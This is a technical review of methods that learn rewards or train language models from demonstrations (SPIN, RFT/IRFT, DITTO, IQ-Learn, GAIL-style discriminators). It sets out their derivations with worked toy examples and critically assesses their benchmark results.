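An SFT model has never trained on a bad answer, which is one reason to distrust the rewards that researchers derive from it. Three algorithms from 2024 have the model write bad answers to train on. Each treats a demonstration as better than the model's own answer to the same prompt, although nobody has compared the two. Li and colleagues proposed Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT) and its implicit version, IRFT, as practical ways to solve their max-min problem. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) arrived at a very similar method, Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), by thinking about games.

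### The three algorithms

RFT trains a reward model and a policy in turn:

1. The policy answers a set of prompts that have demonstrations.
2. The reward model trains on the pairs. Each step raises its score for a demonstration and lowers its score for the policy's answer.
3. The policy trains with PPO to earn a high reward, with the usual KL penalty.

In principle, this cycle repeats many times, but Li and colleagues ran it once in their experiments, so the reward model only learned to tell the demonstrations from the starting model's answers. Only the limited length of training stopped it from indefinitely widening the gap between the scores it gave to each.

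IRFT has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly with DPO's logistic loss, using the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The current model periodically generates new rejected answers.

Chen and colleagues derive the same loss from a game between two versions of one model. The older version generates answers meant to pass for demonstrations, and the newer version learns to distinguish them from real demonstrations. After each round, the newer version becomes the generator for the next.

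SPIN generates responses to all the prompts at once, then trains for two passes over the data before generating again. Li and colleagues point out that its first iteration is therefore IRFT with a single round of generation. They preferred to generate five or eight times during the same two passes. From the second iteration onwards, SPIN also replaces the reference model with the latest policy, whereas IRFT as they define it keeps the reference fixed.

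### Memory and time

Li and colleagues estimate the costs as follows, assuming that the reward model and policy are the same size:

| | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One model in training | One SFT run |
| RFT | One model in training, one in use | Two SFT runs plus generation |
| IRFT and SPIN | One model in training | One SFT run plus generation |

RFT needs about the same computing resources as ordinary RLHF, which is why Li and colleagues tested it only on a small model. The resource estimate for IRFT and SPIN is a little low, because each training example contains two answers instead of one and the loss needs the reference model's probabilities for both. Developers must either keep the reference model in memory or compute these probabilities beforehand.

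Chen and colleagues report times for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. Generating 50,000 answers took 1.45 hours per iteration. Training took 4.3 hours in the first iteration and 8.6 hours in each of the next three, which also reused the previous iteration's answers. The four iterations took about 36 hours in total, including less than 6 hours of generation.

### Why fresh samples cancel out

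Li and colleagues derive IRFT from the gradient of their objective, where *y* is the demonstration and *ỹ* is the model's own answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\nabla\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right]$$

The gradient contrasts demonstrations with generated answers, which they find remarkable because the data contain only demonstrations. But the contrast has no effect on average. The fixed reference model drops out and the term for the model's own answers averages to zero, as it did in Swamy and colleagues' analysis of a linear SPIN, leaving only the SFT gradient.

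Suppose the model can write only two bear stories, one gentle and one funny, and writes the gentle one 20% of the time. The demonstration is the gentle story, and the model's only parameter is the log-odds of writing it. The gradient of log-probability is then 0.8 for the gentle story and −0.2 for the funny one, so SFT makes an update of 0.8. The formula above gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 when the model's own story is gentle and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 when it is funny. Since the model writes the funny story 80% of the time, the average update is also 0.8, so sampling has only added noise.

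The model's own samples are redundant here because a language model's probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others. A separate reward model has no such constraint. RFT therefore needs the policy's answers, because without them the reward model could satisfy its objective by raising all its scores together.

Apart from noise, IRFT and SPIN can differ from SFT only if the samples are out of date or the loss is not linear, and both are true in practice.

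### Stale samples and the logistic loss

Once training has changed the policy, answers from an earlier version π<sub>old</sub> no longer cancel. Their contribution to the update is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

With a linear loss, the policy now moves towards the demonstrations and away from its old samples, so it can overshoot the demonstrations. Suppose labellers write the gentle story 70% of the time and the old policy wrote it 20% of the time. If the current probability is *p*, SFT's average update is 0.7 − *p*, which reaches zero when the model matches the labellers. With stale samples, the update is (0.7 − *p*) − (0.2 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. The model keeps moving towards only gentle stories until it generates new samples, when the update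 changes sign if *p* has passed 0.7.

Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss because it is unbounded. The logistic loss instead gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the model separates the two answers. At the start of a SPIN iteration, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has the same weight, β/2. With fresh samples, the first step is therefore a scaled-down SFT step. After that, the weights differ between pairs and the cancellation is no longer exact.

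If an iteration of SPIN ran until its loss reached the minimum, the new policy would be

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *p* is the demonstrators' distribution. With β at 1, the new policy is *p*, exactly what SFT aims for. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their first three iterations, which makes the exponent 10. In the example, the model would then write the funny story about once in a billion attempts, although labellers write it 30% of the time. Real training stops long before this point, partly because the learning rate is tiny. Chen and colleagues also raised β to 5 for the last iteration, when the model was close to convergence.

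The SPIN paper proves that training converges only when the policy matches the demonstrators, and acknowledges that this limits the model's performance. SFT has the same limit, so if SPIN does better, it must be because it uses limited data more effectively or optimizes better toward the same target.

Li and colleagues' convergence theorem does not explain an advantage over SFT either. It treats out-of-date samples as a source of error and bounds the squared gradient by a quantity of order 1/√(*TK*) + 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of generation rounds and *K* is the number of training steps in each. The second term shrinks only if the model generates many times, so the bound is weak for a single round, which the RFT experiment used. With more frequent generation, IRFT follows its theoretical gradient more closely, but in the experiments that gradient is the language model's own and therefore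 the same as SFT's.

RFT is more plausibly different because its reward model is a separate network, which may generalise differently from the policy. PPO then has to find answers that the reward model scores highly. The argument that judging can be easier than writing applies here, if it applies to demonstrations at all.

### RFT and IRFT in experiments

Li and colleagues tested RFT with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They first fine-tuned the policy on 160,000 chosen answers from Anthropic-HH. Then they used Beaver-7B, a public reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, to select the 10,000 highest-scoring answers. They trained one copy of the policy on these by SFT and another by RFT, and used Beaver-7B again to score the models' answers. The RFT model's answers scored higher on average than those of either SFT model.

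This design is reasonable as a simulation. If Beaver's score is the true reward, the experiment tests whether RFT recovers it from good examples better than SFT does. But it doesn't show that people would prefer RFT's answers. If Beaver overrates cautious answers, for example, the selected answers will be unusually cautious, RFT's reward model can learn to favour caution, and Beaver will then give RFT's answers high scores. A different judge would have made the result more convincing. The "demonstrations" also contain a lot of preference information, because human raters had picked each one over an alternative and a model of human preferences had then picked the best of those.

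For IRFT, Li and colleagues used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI models. They measured the average score on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Pythia started at 37.27. Zephyr-7B started at 59.48, having already had SFT on UltraChat.

| Rounds of generation per two passes | Pythia, two passes | Pythia, four passes | Zephyr, two passes | Zephyr, four passes |
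|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 37.18 | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| 5 | 37.36 | 37.69 | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| 8 | 37.43 | 37.57 | 59.85 | 60.25 |

Pythia averaged 37.27 after SFT. IRFT's best result was 0.42 points higher, and on Zephyr its best result beat SPIN's by 0.01. Li and colleagues conclude that reward learning is beneficial and recommend five rounds, but differences this small are weak evidence. Pythia's score on GSM8K, the mathematics test, rose from 1.44% to 2.43%, or 13 more correct answers out of 1,319. On MMLU, which has four options per question, Pythia scored about 25% throughout, about the score expected from random guessing. The tables give one score per setting with no error bars, and Li and colleagues chose the number of rounds using the same benchmark on which they report results.

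There is also no clear relationship between fresh samples and performance. On Zephyr, five rounds did better than one after two passes, but eight rounds did worse than either.

The strongest result for IRFT is in an appendix, where Li and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Further SFT raised Zephyr's average from 59.48 to 59.86, SPIN raised it to 60.13, and IRFT with five rounds raised it to 60.87. Li and colleagues had left further SFT out of the main Zephyr comparison on the grounds that it would only harm the model, and its gain here weakens that reason.

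The benchmarks are a poor test of the theory. They date from 2018 to 2021, and five of the six are multiple-choice tests, which the software scores by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer. A method that helps a model recover from its own mistakes in long answers could therefore show almost no benefit on these benchmarks.

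### Chosen and rejected answers

Li and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that their methods learn what people prefer. They trained Pythia on only the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH, then measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs. On average, the model gave higher log-probability to the rejected answers after SFT, but to the chosen answers after RFT and IRFT.

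This result is desirable, since the model's own answers may share faults with the rejected ones, but the effect is small. The axis in Li and colleagues' plot runs only from about −0.04 to 0.12. Even at the top of that range, a chosen answer would be just 13% more probable than a rejected one, while people often strongly prefer one to the other. The average may also be unrepresentative, because a few long answers with extreme log-probabilities can outweigh many short ones.

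Li and colleagues also tested their LoRA-trained Zephyr models on UltraFeedback, which they had not used in training. They measured how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer.

| | Preferred answer gets the higher reward |
|---|---|
| Further SFT | 42.6% |
| SPIN | 42.8% |
| IRFT, five rounds | 55.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so IRFT's reward carries a little information about preferences. The rewards from SFT and SPIN do worse than guessing. Reversing SFT's reward would give 57.4%, better than IRFT's. This suggests that the ratios largely reflect something other than quality, such as length or style, and that IRFT changed the direction of this bias more than it learned what people want. The result also weakens the case for using the change in probability during SFT as a reward, although the reference model here had already been fine-tuned.

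### SPIN's gains and later attempts to reproduce them

Chen and colleagues reported much larger gains from SPIN. They too started from Zephyr-7B, and they used 50,000 of the UltraChat demonstrations it had already been trained on. Over four iterations, the leaderboard average rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Another pass of SFT instead reduced it to 57.23. DPO on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 reached 61.31 from the same starting point, and SPIN passed that score in its second iteration without any preference data. Extra passes within the first iteration did not match the second iteration's score, which is evidence that the new samples matter.

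Two tests account for nearly four-fifths of the rise. The GSM8K score rose 12 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose 11.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to the choice of starting model. They believe that Chen and colleagues used an early version of Zephyr, released before its SFT was complete. When they ran both versions with the same software, the early one scored 26.2% on GSM8K and the newer one 34.2%. Both papers report about 36% on GSM8K after two iterations of SPIN, but Chen and colleagues started from 26.8% and Li and colleagues from 31.9%. SPIN therefore seems to have made up for some of the training that the early checkpoint lacked.

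The rise on TruthfulQA may partly reflect a change in style, which doesn't guarantee more careful answers. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, Zephyr invented exact percentages, while the demonstration began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After an iteration of SPIN, the model began with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. But when asked about the economy of Horsham, the model from the third iteration gave the disclaimer and then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place, attributing them to a consultancy's report.

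Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, with five random seeds and three newer or similar models. They too trained on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The table shows average scores on four multiple-choice tests. SPACE and SPIF are later variants of SPIN.

| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
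| Before training | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN, one iteration | 64.00 | 64.19 | 72.97 |
| SPIN, three iterations | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE, three iterations | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF, three iterations | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

After three iterations and the extra computation they required, SPIN was within 0.2 points of SFT on every model, roughly as one would expect from the gradient argument.

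### Repairing SPIN

SPIN can also get worse if it runs for too long. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that its average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. They blame the loss, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, that difference is zero for every policy, so the loss provides no gradient to train on.

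When the model's answer matches the demonstration word for word, the logistic loss is the same for every policy. If the model instead varies its answers in the same way as the demonstrators do, the loss is lowest at the current policy, as Chen and colleagues proved. The average gradient is zero at that point, but random differences between individual pairs can still change the model.

SPACE trains the model to classify each answer separately as a demonstration or its own sample, so the loss doesn't vanish when a demonstration and a sample are identical. With 50,000 demonstrations, it outperformed SFT with 200,000. The optimal policy is still the demonstrators' distribution.

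*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes another problem with SPIN. As training progressed, demonstrations had a higher implicit reward than the model's answers but a lower probability. This can happen because the reward measures only the change in probability since the last iteration. The paper's method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and uses log-probability itself as the reward. It also adds a third answer, written by the model before any training, and trains the policy to rank the demonstration above its recent answer and the recent answer above the original one. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first no longer does. With a quarter of the demonstrations, T-SPIN performed about as well as SFT on the full set, or better.

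Li, Zhang and colleagues think SPIN's unbounded reward causes the trouble. They measured gradients of around 10,000 at the start of training, which then collapsed to around 0.0001. Their alternative, SPIF, uses a squared-error loss that pulls the implicit reward towards a fixed positive value for demonstrations and towards the corresponding negative value for the model's answers. Its gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100, and it beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points in their tests. A limit on the reward was also the difference between IRL and SFT in the example with three possible answers. The improvement may therefore come from regularisation, which SFT could also use. A comparison with a well-regularised SFT baseline would show how much the model's own samples add.

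### DITTO and personal style

The most convincing use of this idea is on a much smaller scale. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for training a model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples. DITTO begins with a short round of SFT on the examples. The model then writes several answers to each prompt. DITTO assumes that the person's text is best, that the current model's answers come next, and that answers from earlier versions are worse the older they are. DPO trains the model on pairs from this ranking. In 70% of the pairs, the person's text is compared with the current model's, in 20% it is compared with an earlier model's, and the other 10% compare two versions of the model. As training continues, the model writes new answers, and DITTO keeps the old ones for the comparisons with earlier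 models. The reference model stays fixed.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on seven texts by each of 20 authors, half of them writers of emails and blog posts and half of them journalists. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. The figures are average win rates against the other methods:

| | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
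| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

SPIN did worse than SFT on both datasets. In tests that changed parts of DITTO, its win rate on the emails and blogs fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its answers at the start, and to 63.6% without the comparisons against earlier models. Removing the comparisons between model versions lowered the win rate by only 2 points. Updating the reference model in each round, as SPIN does, caused the largest fall, to 45.8%.

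Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which the logistic loss could explain. With a fixed reference, the gap between the rewards grows during training, so the gradient shrinks. Updating the reference resets the gap to zero, which restores the gradient to full strength on the same seven texts.

DITTO's assumption that the demonstration is better is also much safer than SPIN's. A language model may well answer a general question better than a labeller does, but it can hardly write more like a particular person than that person does. For the same reason, the GPT-4 results show that DITTO is better at imitation, not that it has learned what makes a text good.

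A study with 16 people, many of them doctoral students used to prompting language models, compared DITTO with SFT and GPT-4. Each participant supplied four example emails, often by rewriting GPT-4's drafts. They then compared outputs for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt 51.6%, and GPT-4 with prompts the participants wrote themselves 46.9%. The sample is small, but the people who wrote the demonstrations preferred DITTO's outputs to those of the model trained only to imitate them.

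## Token-level inverse reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset

RFT, IRFT and SPIN all pause training so the model can generate answers, which is slow. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a method that learns a reward from the demonstrations alone. The method adapts inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021 for control tasks. Its loss is the usual SFT loss with one extra term.

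The method relies on the value *V* of a partial answer, the reward the policy can expect from that point to the end. A half-finished proof heading for a dead end has a low value even if every line so far is correct. The Q-function, *Q*, gives the value of adding a particular token and then continuing as well as possible. Both are "soft" when they include a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. As in *Generalist Reward Models*, the language model's logits serve as *Q* and determine *V*.

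### How the samples drop out

Wulfmeier and colleagues want the policy to pass through the same partial answers as the demonstrators and to choose the same next tokens there. They measure the mismatch with the χ² divergence and add an entropy bonus of weight λ. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Minimising a divergence is equivalent to a contest between a reward that separates the demonstrations from the policy's answers and a policy that tries to earn that reward. Li and colleagues' max-min problem has the same structure.
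2. For any fixed reward, the best policy satisfies *r* = λ log π + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′), the formula of Cao and colleagues. The learner can therefore search over policies and values and read off the reward afterwards.
3. The policy's own answers now matter only through the sum of *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′) over their tokens. Successive terms cancel until only the value of the prompt is left. Demonstrations start from the same prompts, so they give the same total and can replace the generated answers.
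4. With the χ² divergence, the terms that are linear in the reward cancel too. The loss that remains is −λ log π plus a multiple of *r*².

Dividing by λ, measuring values in units of λ and absorbing a constant gives

$$\min_{\pi,V}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the SFT loss, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The extra term squares the reward that the model's logits imply for the demonstrated token, which keeps these rewards small.

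Li and colleagues needed samples because they could not compute log *Z*(*x*), which requires a sum over every possible answer. Here the corresponding quantity is *V*(*x*), which requires only a sum over the vocabulary at the first position. But the policy's logits now determine the reward, so developers cannot give it a simple form of its own, and the argument that a simple reward is easier to learn than a policy no longer applies.

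### The extra term on a two-token answer

Suppose the prompt is a question about which animal should visit the beach, and the demonstration is "brown bear". The model gives "brown" a probability of 50% and then "bear" 80%. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the logits imply a value of 2 before the first token and 1 after it. The value of a finished answer is zero.

| Token | Log-probability | Value before | Value after | Implied reward | Squared |
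|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | −0.69 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| bear | −0.22 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Training can remove this penalty by changing the values to 0.92 and 0.22, which makes both rewards zero without changing either probability. These values are the negative log-probabilities of the remaining text, so the extra term trains the network to predict how unlikely the rest of an answer is.

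The term affects probabilities when several answers share one value. Suppose labellers say "brown bear" 90% of the time and "polar bear" 10%, and the second token is certain once the first is known. Both answers share the value of the prompt, which cannot match two different log-probabilities, so minimizing the loss moves their probabilities closer together. SFT gives "brown bear" 90%, while the new loss gives it 88% with λ at 0.1 and 78% with λ at 1.

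This flattening would make a model's answers more varied. But most demonstration datasets have only one answer per prompt, so a sufficiently flexible network could give each prompt its own value and avoid the penalty entirely. With such data, any effect on the policy must come from similar prompts sharing parameters.

### Results on T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of models from two older Google families: T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a PaLM 2 model called Gecko. The tasks were mathematics (GSM8K), one-sentence news summaries (XSUM), the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used (TLDR), and English-to-German translation (WMT22). They compared IQ-Learn with SFT, with SFT plus an entropy bonus at each token, and with GAIL, an adversarial method that gets its reward from a classifier trained to recognise demonstrations.

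On T5, IQ-Learn scored slightly better than SFT on both GSM8K and XSUM, with clearer gains in mathematics. Its answers were also more varied, as measured by their overlap with each other. The entropy bonus made SFT's answers more varied too, but it greatly reduced their accuracy, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the larger models' performance on XSUM. GAIL needed a model already trained with SFT and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

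On PaLM 2, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, since a lower temperature usually gives better but more uniform answers. IQ-Learn reached higher scores than SFT on all three tasks they tried, mainly at low temperatures. The translation results also show how much the weight of the extra term matters. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation:

| λ | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
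|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 1 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

A gain of two points is substantial, but oddly, a λ of 0.05 achieves nearly all of it. In the bear example, that weight would move the probability only from 90% to 89%. The extra term may help simply by stopping the logits from drifting. Developers sometimes penalise *V*² for this purpose, so SFT with that penalty would have been a useful baseline.

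IQ-Learn's advantage over SFT is clearer on small datasets. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 on subsets of XSUM, SFT's scores fell during training, most of all on the smallest subset. IQ-Learn's scores did not fall, and the entropy bonus did not work as well. They also found that IQ-Learn brought larger gains on tasks with longer answers, and they link both patterns to compounding error. That may be right, but the formula does not obviously explain the resistance to overfitting. A model that has memorised an answer gives each of its tokens a probability near 1, and it can then set every value to zero without penalty.

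The method is cheap. The table gives milliseconds per training step:

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL, without sampling | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Extra time to sample a batch of answers | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

An IQ-Learn step takes 4% to 44% longer than an SFT step, partly because of larger batches in the timing test. On the largest model, generating answers would add more time than the IQ-Learn step itself.

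### Why on-policy samples add little

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried an online version that mixes some of the policy's own answers into training. The squared term applies to these answers too, while the likelihood term applies only to demonstrations. With T5-base on GSM8K, this made answers considerably more varied but hardly more accurate. In translation, the best validation score rose only from 29.20 to 29.46.

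Their explanation is that a language model cannot take back a token, which is also Swamy and colleagues' objection to on-policy arguments. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a row towards a goal, and a random 10% of its moves go the wrong way. The demonstrations contain no mistakes. When the agent could step back into the row after an error, online training raised its success rate by over 11% compared with offline training. When it could not, the difference was within the margin of error. This supports the explanation, although errors are less final for reasoning models than the toy problem assumes.

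If the trouble is that models cannot undo a token, one remedy is a backspace action that deletes the last token, which *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already added. Its loss is from the same family as IQ-Learn's, but it requires samples from the model. Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a random token followed by a backspace into the training text.

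With small adapters fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B, SequenceMatch was more accurate than likelihood training on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases, but the gain was small unless the training data contained some artificial errors. In four examples with wrong digits planted at the start of the solution, the model deleted them every time, though it didn't always go on to find the right answer.

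On web text, they used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text:

| | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| Likelihood training with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| Likelihood training with a penalty for repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

Backspace alone did not help, so the different loss also seems necessary. The lead over a simple repetition penalty is within the error bars.

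### What the extracted rewards predict

Better policies alone would justify the extra term, but a reward that measures quality could also be used later in the pipeline, so Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether their rewards do. They had models answer the validation prompts, added up the implied reward over each answer, and calculated its rank correlation with standard metrics. A correlation of 1 means the reward and the metric rank the answers identically. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

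| Task | Metric | IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy, without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

In translation, the correlation rose with λ. The researchers suggest that the reward does poorly on GSM8K because accuracy depends only on the final number, whereas the reward adds up contributions from the whole solution. This is a serious weakness, since a reward for mathematics has to penalize fluent solutions that go wrong.

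All the IQ-Learn figures come from the online version, which draws a tenth of its training mixture from the policy's own answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that these samples were important for consistent correlations across tasks. So although the version that avoids sampling improves the policy, developers who want to reuse the reward would probably still need to sample from the policy.

SFT's near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence against it than they appear. SFT leaves the value of each prompt arbitrary, and the correlations are computed over whole validation sets, so differences between prompts could hide any information in the log-probabilities. IQ-Learn gives the values a meaning, which may explain part of its lead. A better test would be whether each reward is higher for the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is what reinforcement learning needs. The summarisation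 and translation metrics also measure similarity to a reference, so high correlations with them do not show that people would prefer the answers with higher rewards.

### Larger models

Little published work applies the likelihood-plus-regulariser objective to models larger than those in the DeepMind study. The most similar objective is the Pearson loss, which Wang and colleagues tested on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It comes from the same χ² divergence but replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the base model.

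The pretrained model may be a poor starting point, because pretraining leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary and the values they imply may be far off. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for Q-learning with rewards that the developer supplies. If the reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it, but a naive loss still changes its logits to correct the values. *ShiQ* solves this by measuring logits and values relative to the reference model's. Wulfmeier and colleagues found they did not need this correction, but a larger model might.

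*Beyond Imitation* tests a method that needs less compute on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method runs ordinary SFT on 100,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a reward for each token. The reward is the log ratio of the token's probability under the final SFT model to its probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat the SFT models in 57% to 67% of AlpacaEval comparisons. These win rates are not corrected for length, and a log ratio of this kind tends to reward longer answers.

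Rewarding each token separately worked better than giving the same total reward at the end, by 1 to 3 points on three models and by 14 on Mistral-7B. The gain must therefore come from making the reward easier to learn from. Including the SFT model's values in the reward lowered the win rate by 2 to 7 points, which makes sense if SFT leaves those values arbitrary. The squared term in IQ-Learn should make them more reliable, but *Beyond Imitation* did not test this.

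Other researchers have used adversarial methods to learn a reward from demonstrations. *AIRL-S* (2025) discusses IQ-Learn but uses adversarial IRL to score the steps of a model's reasoning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) cites the DeepMind study as an alternative to likelihood training, but gets its reward from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers.

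## Discriminators as reward models for assistant behaviour

IQ-Learn derives its reward from the policy's logits, so developers have little control over what the reward depends on. A discriminator gives them more control, because it is a separate classifier whose inputs they choose. But it can tell demonstrations from the policy's answers by any difference between them, even an irrelevant one such as how often they use bullet points.

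### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method for control tasks. Applied to a language model, it is a loop:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts that have demonstrations.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these answers from the demonstrations.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with more reward for answers that the discriminator takes for demonstrations.
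4. The loop starts again with new answers.

Write *D* for the probability that the discriminator gives to an answer being a demonstration. If it trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy answers, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^{*}(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D^{*}}{1-D^{*}}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose again that labellers write the gentle bear story 70% of the time and the policy writes it 20%. The best discriminator gives the gentle story a 78% chance of being a demonstration and the funny one 27%, so the policy shifts towards gentle stories. Once it writes them 70% of the time, both chances are 50% and every answer earns the same reward.

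A discriminator therefore measures how demonstrations differ from the policy's current answers, not how good the answers are. If every demonstration and every policy answer is a story with a bear in it, the discriminator doesn't learn that the story needs a bear. If training succeeds completely, the policy's answers match the demonstrations, so the final discriminator has no difference to detect and is useless as a reward model. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that, for language models, the learned reward depends on which of the model's answers the discriminator trains against.

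Developers can also use the log-odds on the right of the formula to minimise the reverse KL divergence, which SFT cannot do. The average of these log-odds over the policy's answers equals minus that divergence, and a discriminator can estimate it from samples. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use this to argue that adversarial training concentrates probability on the demonstrators' most typical answers, whereas SFT spreads it over all of them.

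That depends on which function of *D* serves as the reward. Ho and Ermon's version minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from an equal mixture of both. This divergence averages 0.11 for the broad bear-story policy compared earlier and 0.19 for the narrow one. Minimising it therefore favours the broad policy, as SFT's objective does, even though a third of that policy's stories are bad.

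Ho and Ermon also proved that, in general, inferring a reward by IRL and then optimising it gives the policy closest to the expert's, where the measure of closeness depends on how the learner penalises complicated or extreme rewards. With no penalty, the policy copies the expert exactly. The example with three possible answers was a special case of this.

In experiments on nine simulated control tasks, the adversarial method usually beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every size of dataset. On one task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

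### Early adversarial text models

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to text. Image generators can train directly on a discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel slightly. Words can't be changed slightly, so Yu and colleagues used the discriminator's probability as a reward for reinforcement learning. To score a half-written sentence, they had the generator finish it several times and averaged the discriminator's scores. They reported better poems, speeches and music than likelihood training produced.

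Many variants followed, but Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found that their apparent success came largely from poor evaluation. Most papers had measured the quality of individual sentences and ignored variety, so a model that repeated one good sentence could get a perfect score. Lowering a model's sampling temperature improves quality but reduces variety. On a common synthetic test where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of four adversarial methods scored 6.91. A model trained by likelihood scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 but 5.50 at 0.4.

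Caccia and colleagues then compared models across a range of temperatures. Likelihood training gave better quality at every level of variety, even though they had used six times as many runs to tune their adversarial model. They concluded that compounding error was less of a problem for text than the difficulty of adversarial training.

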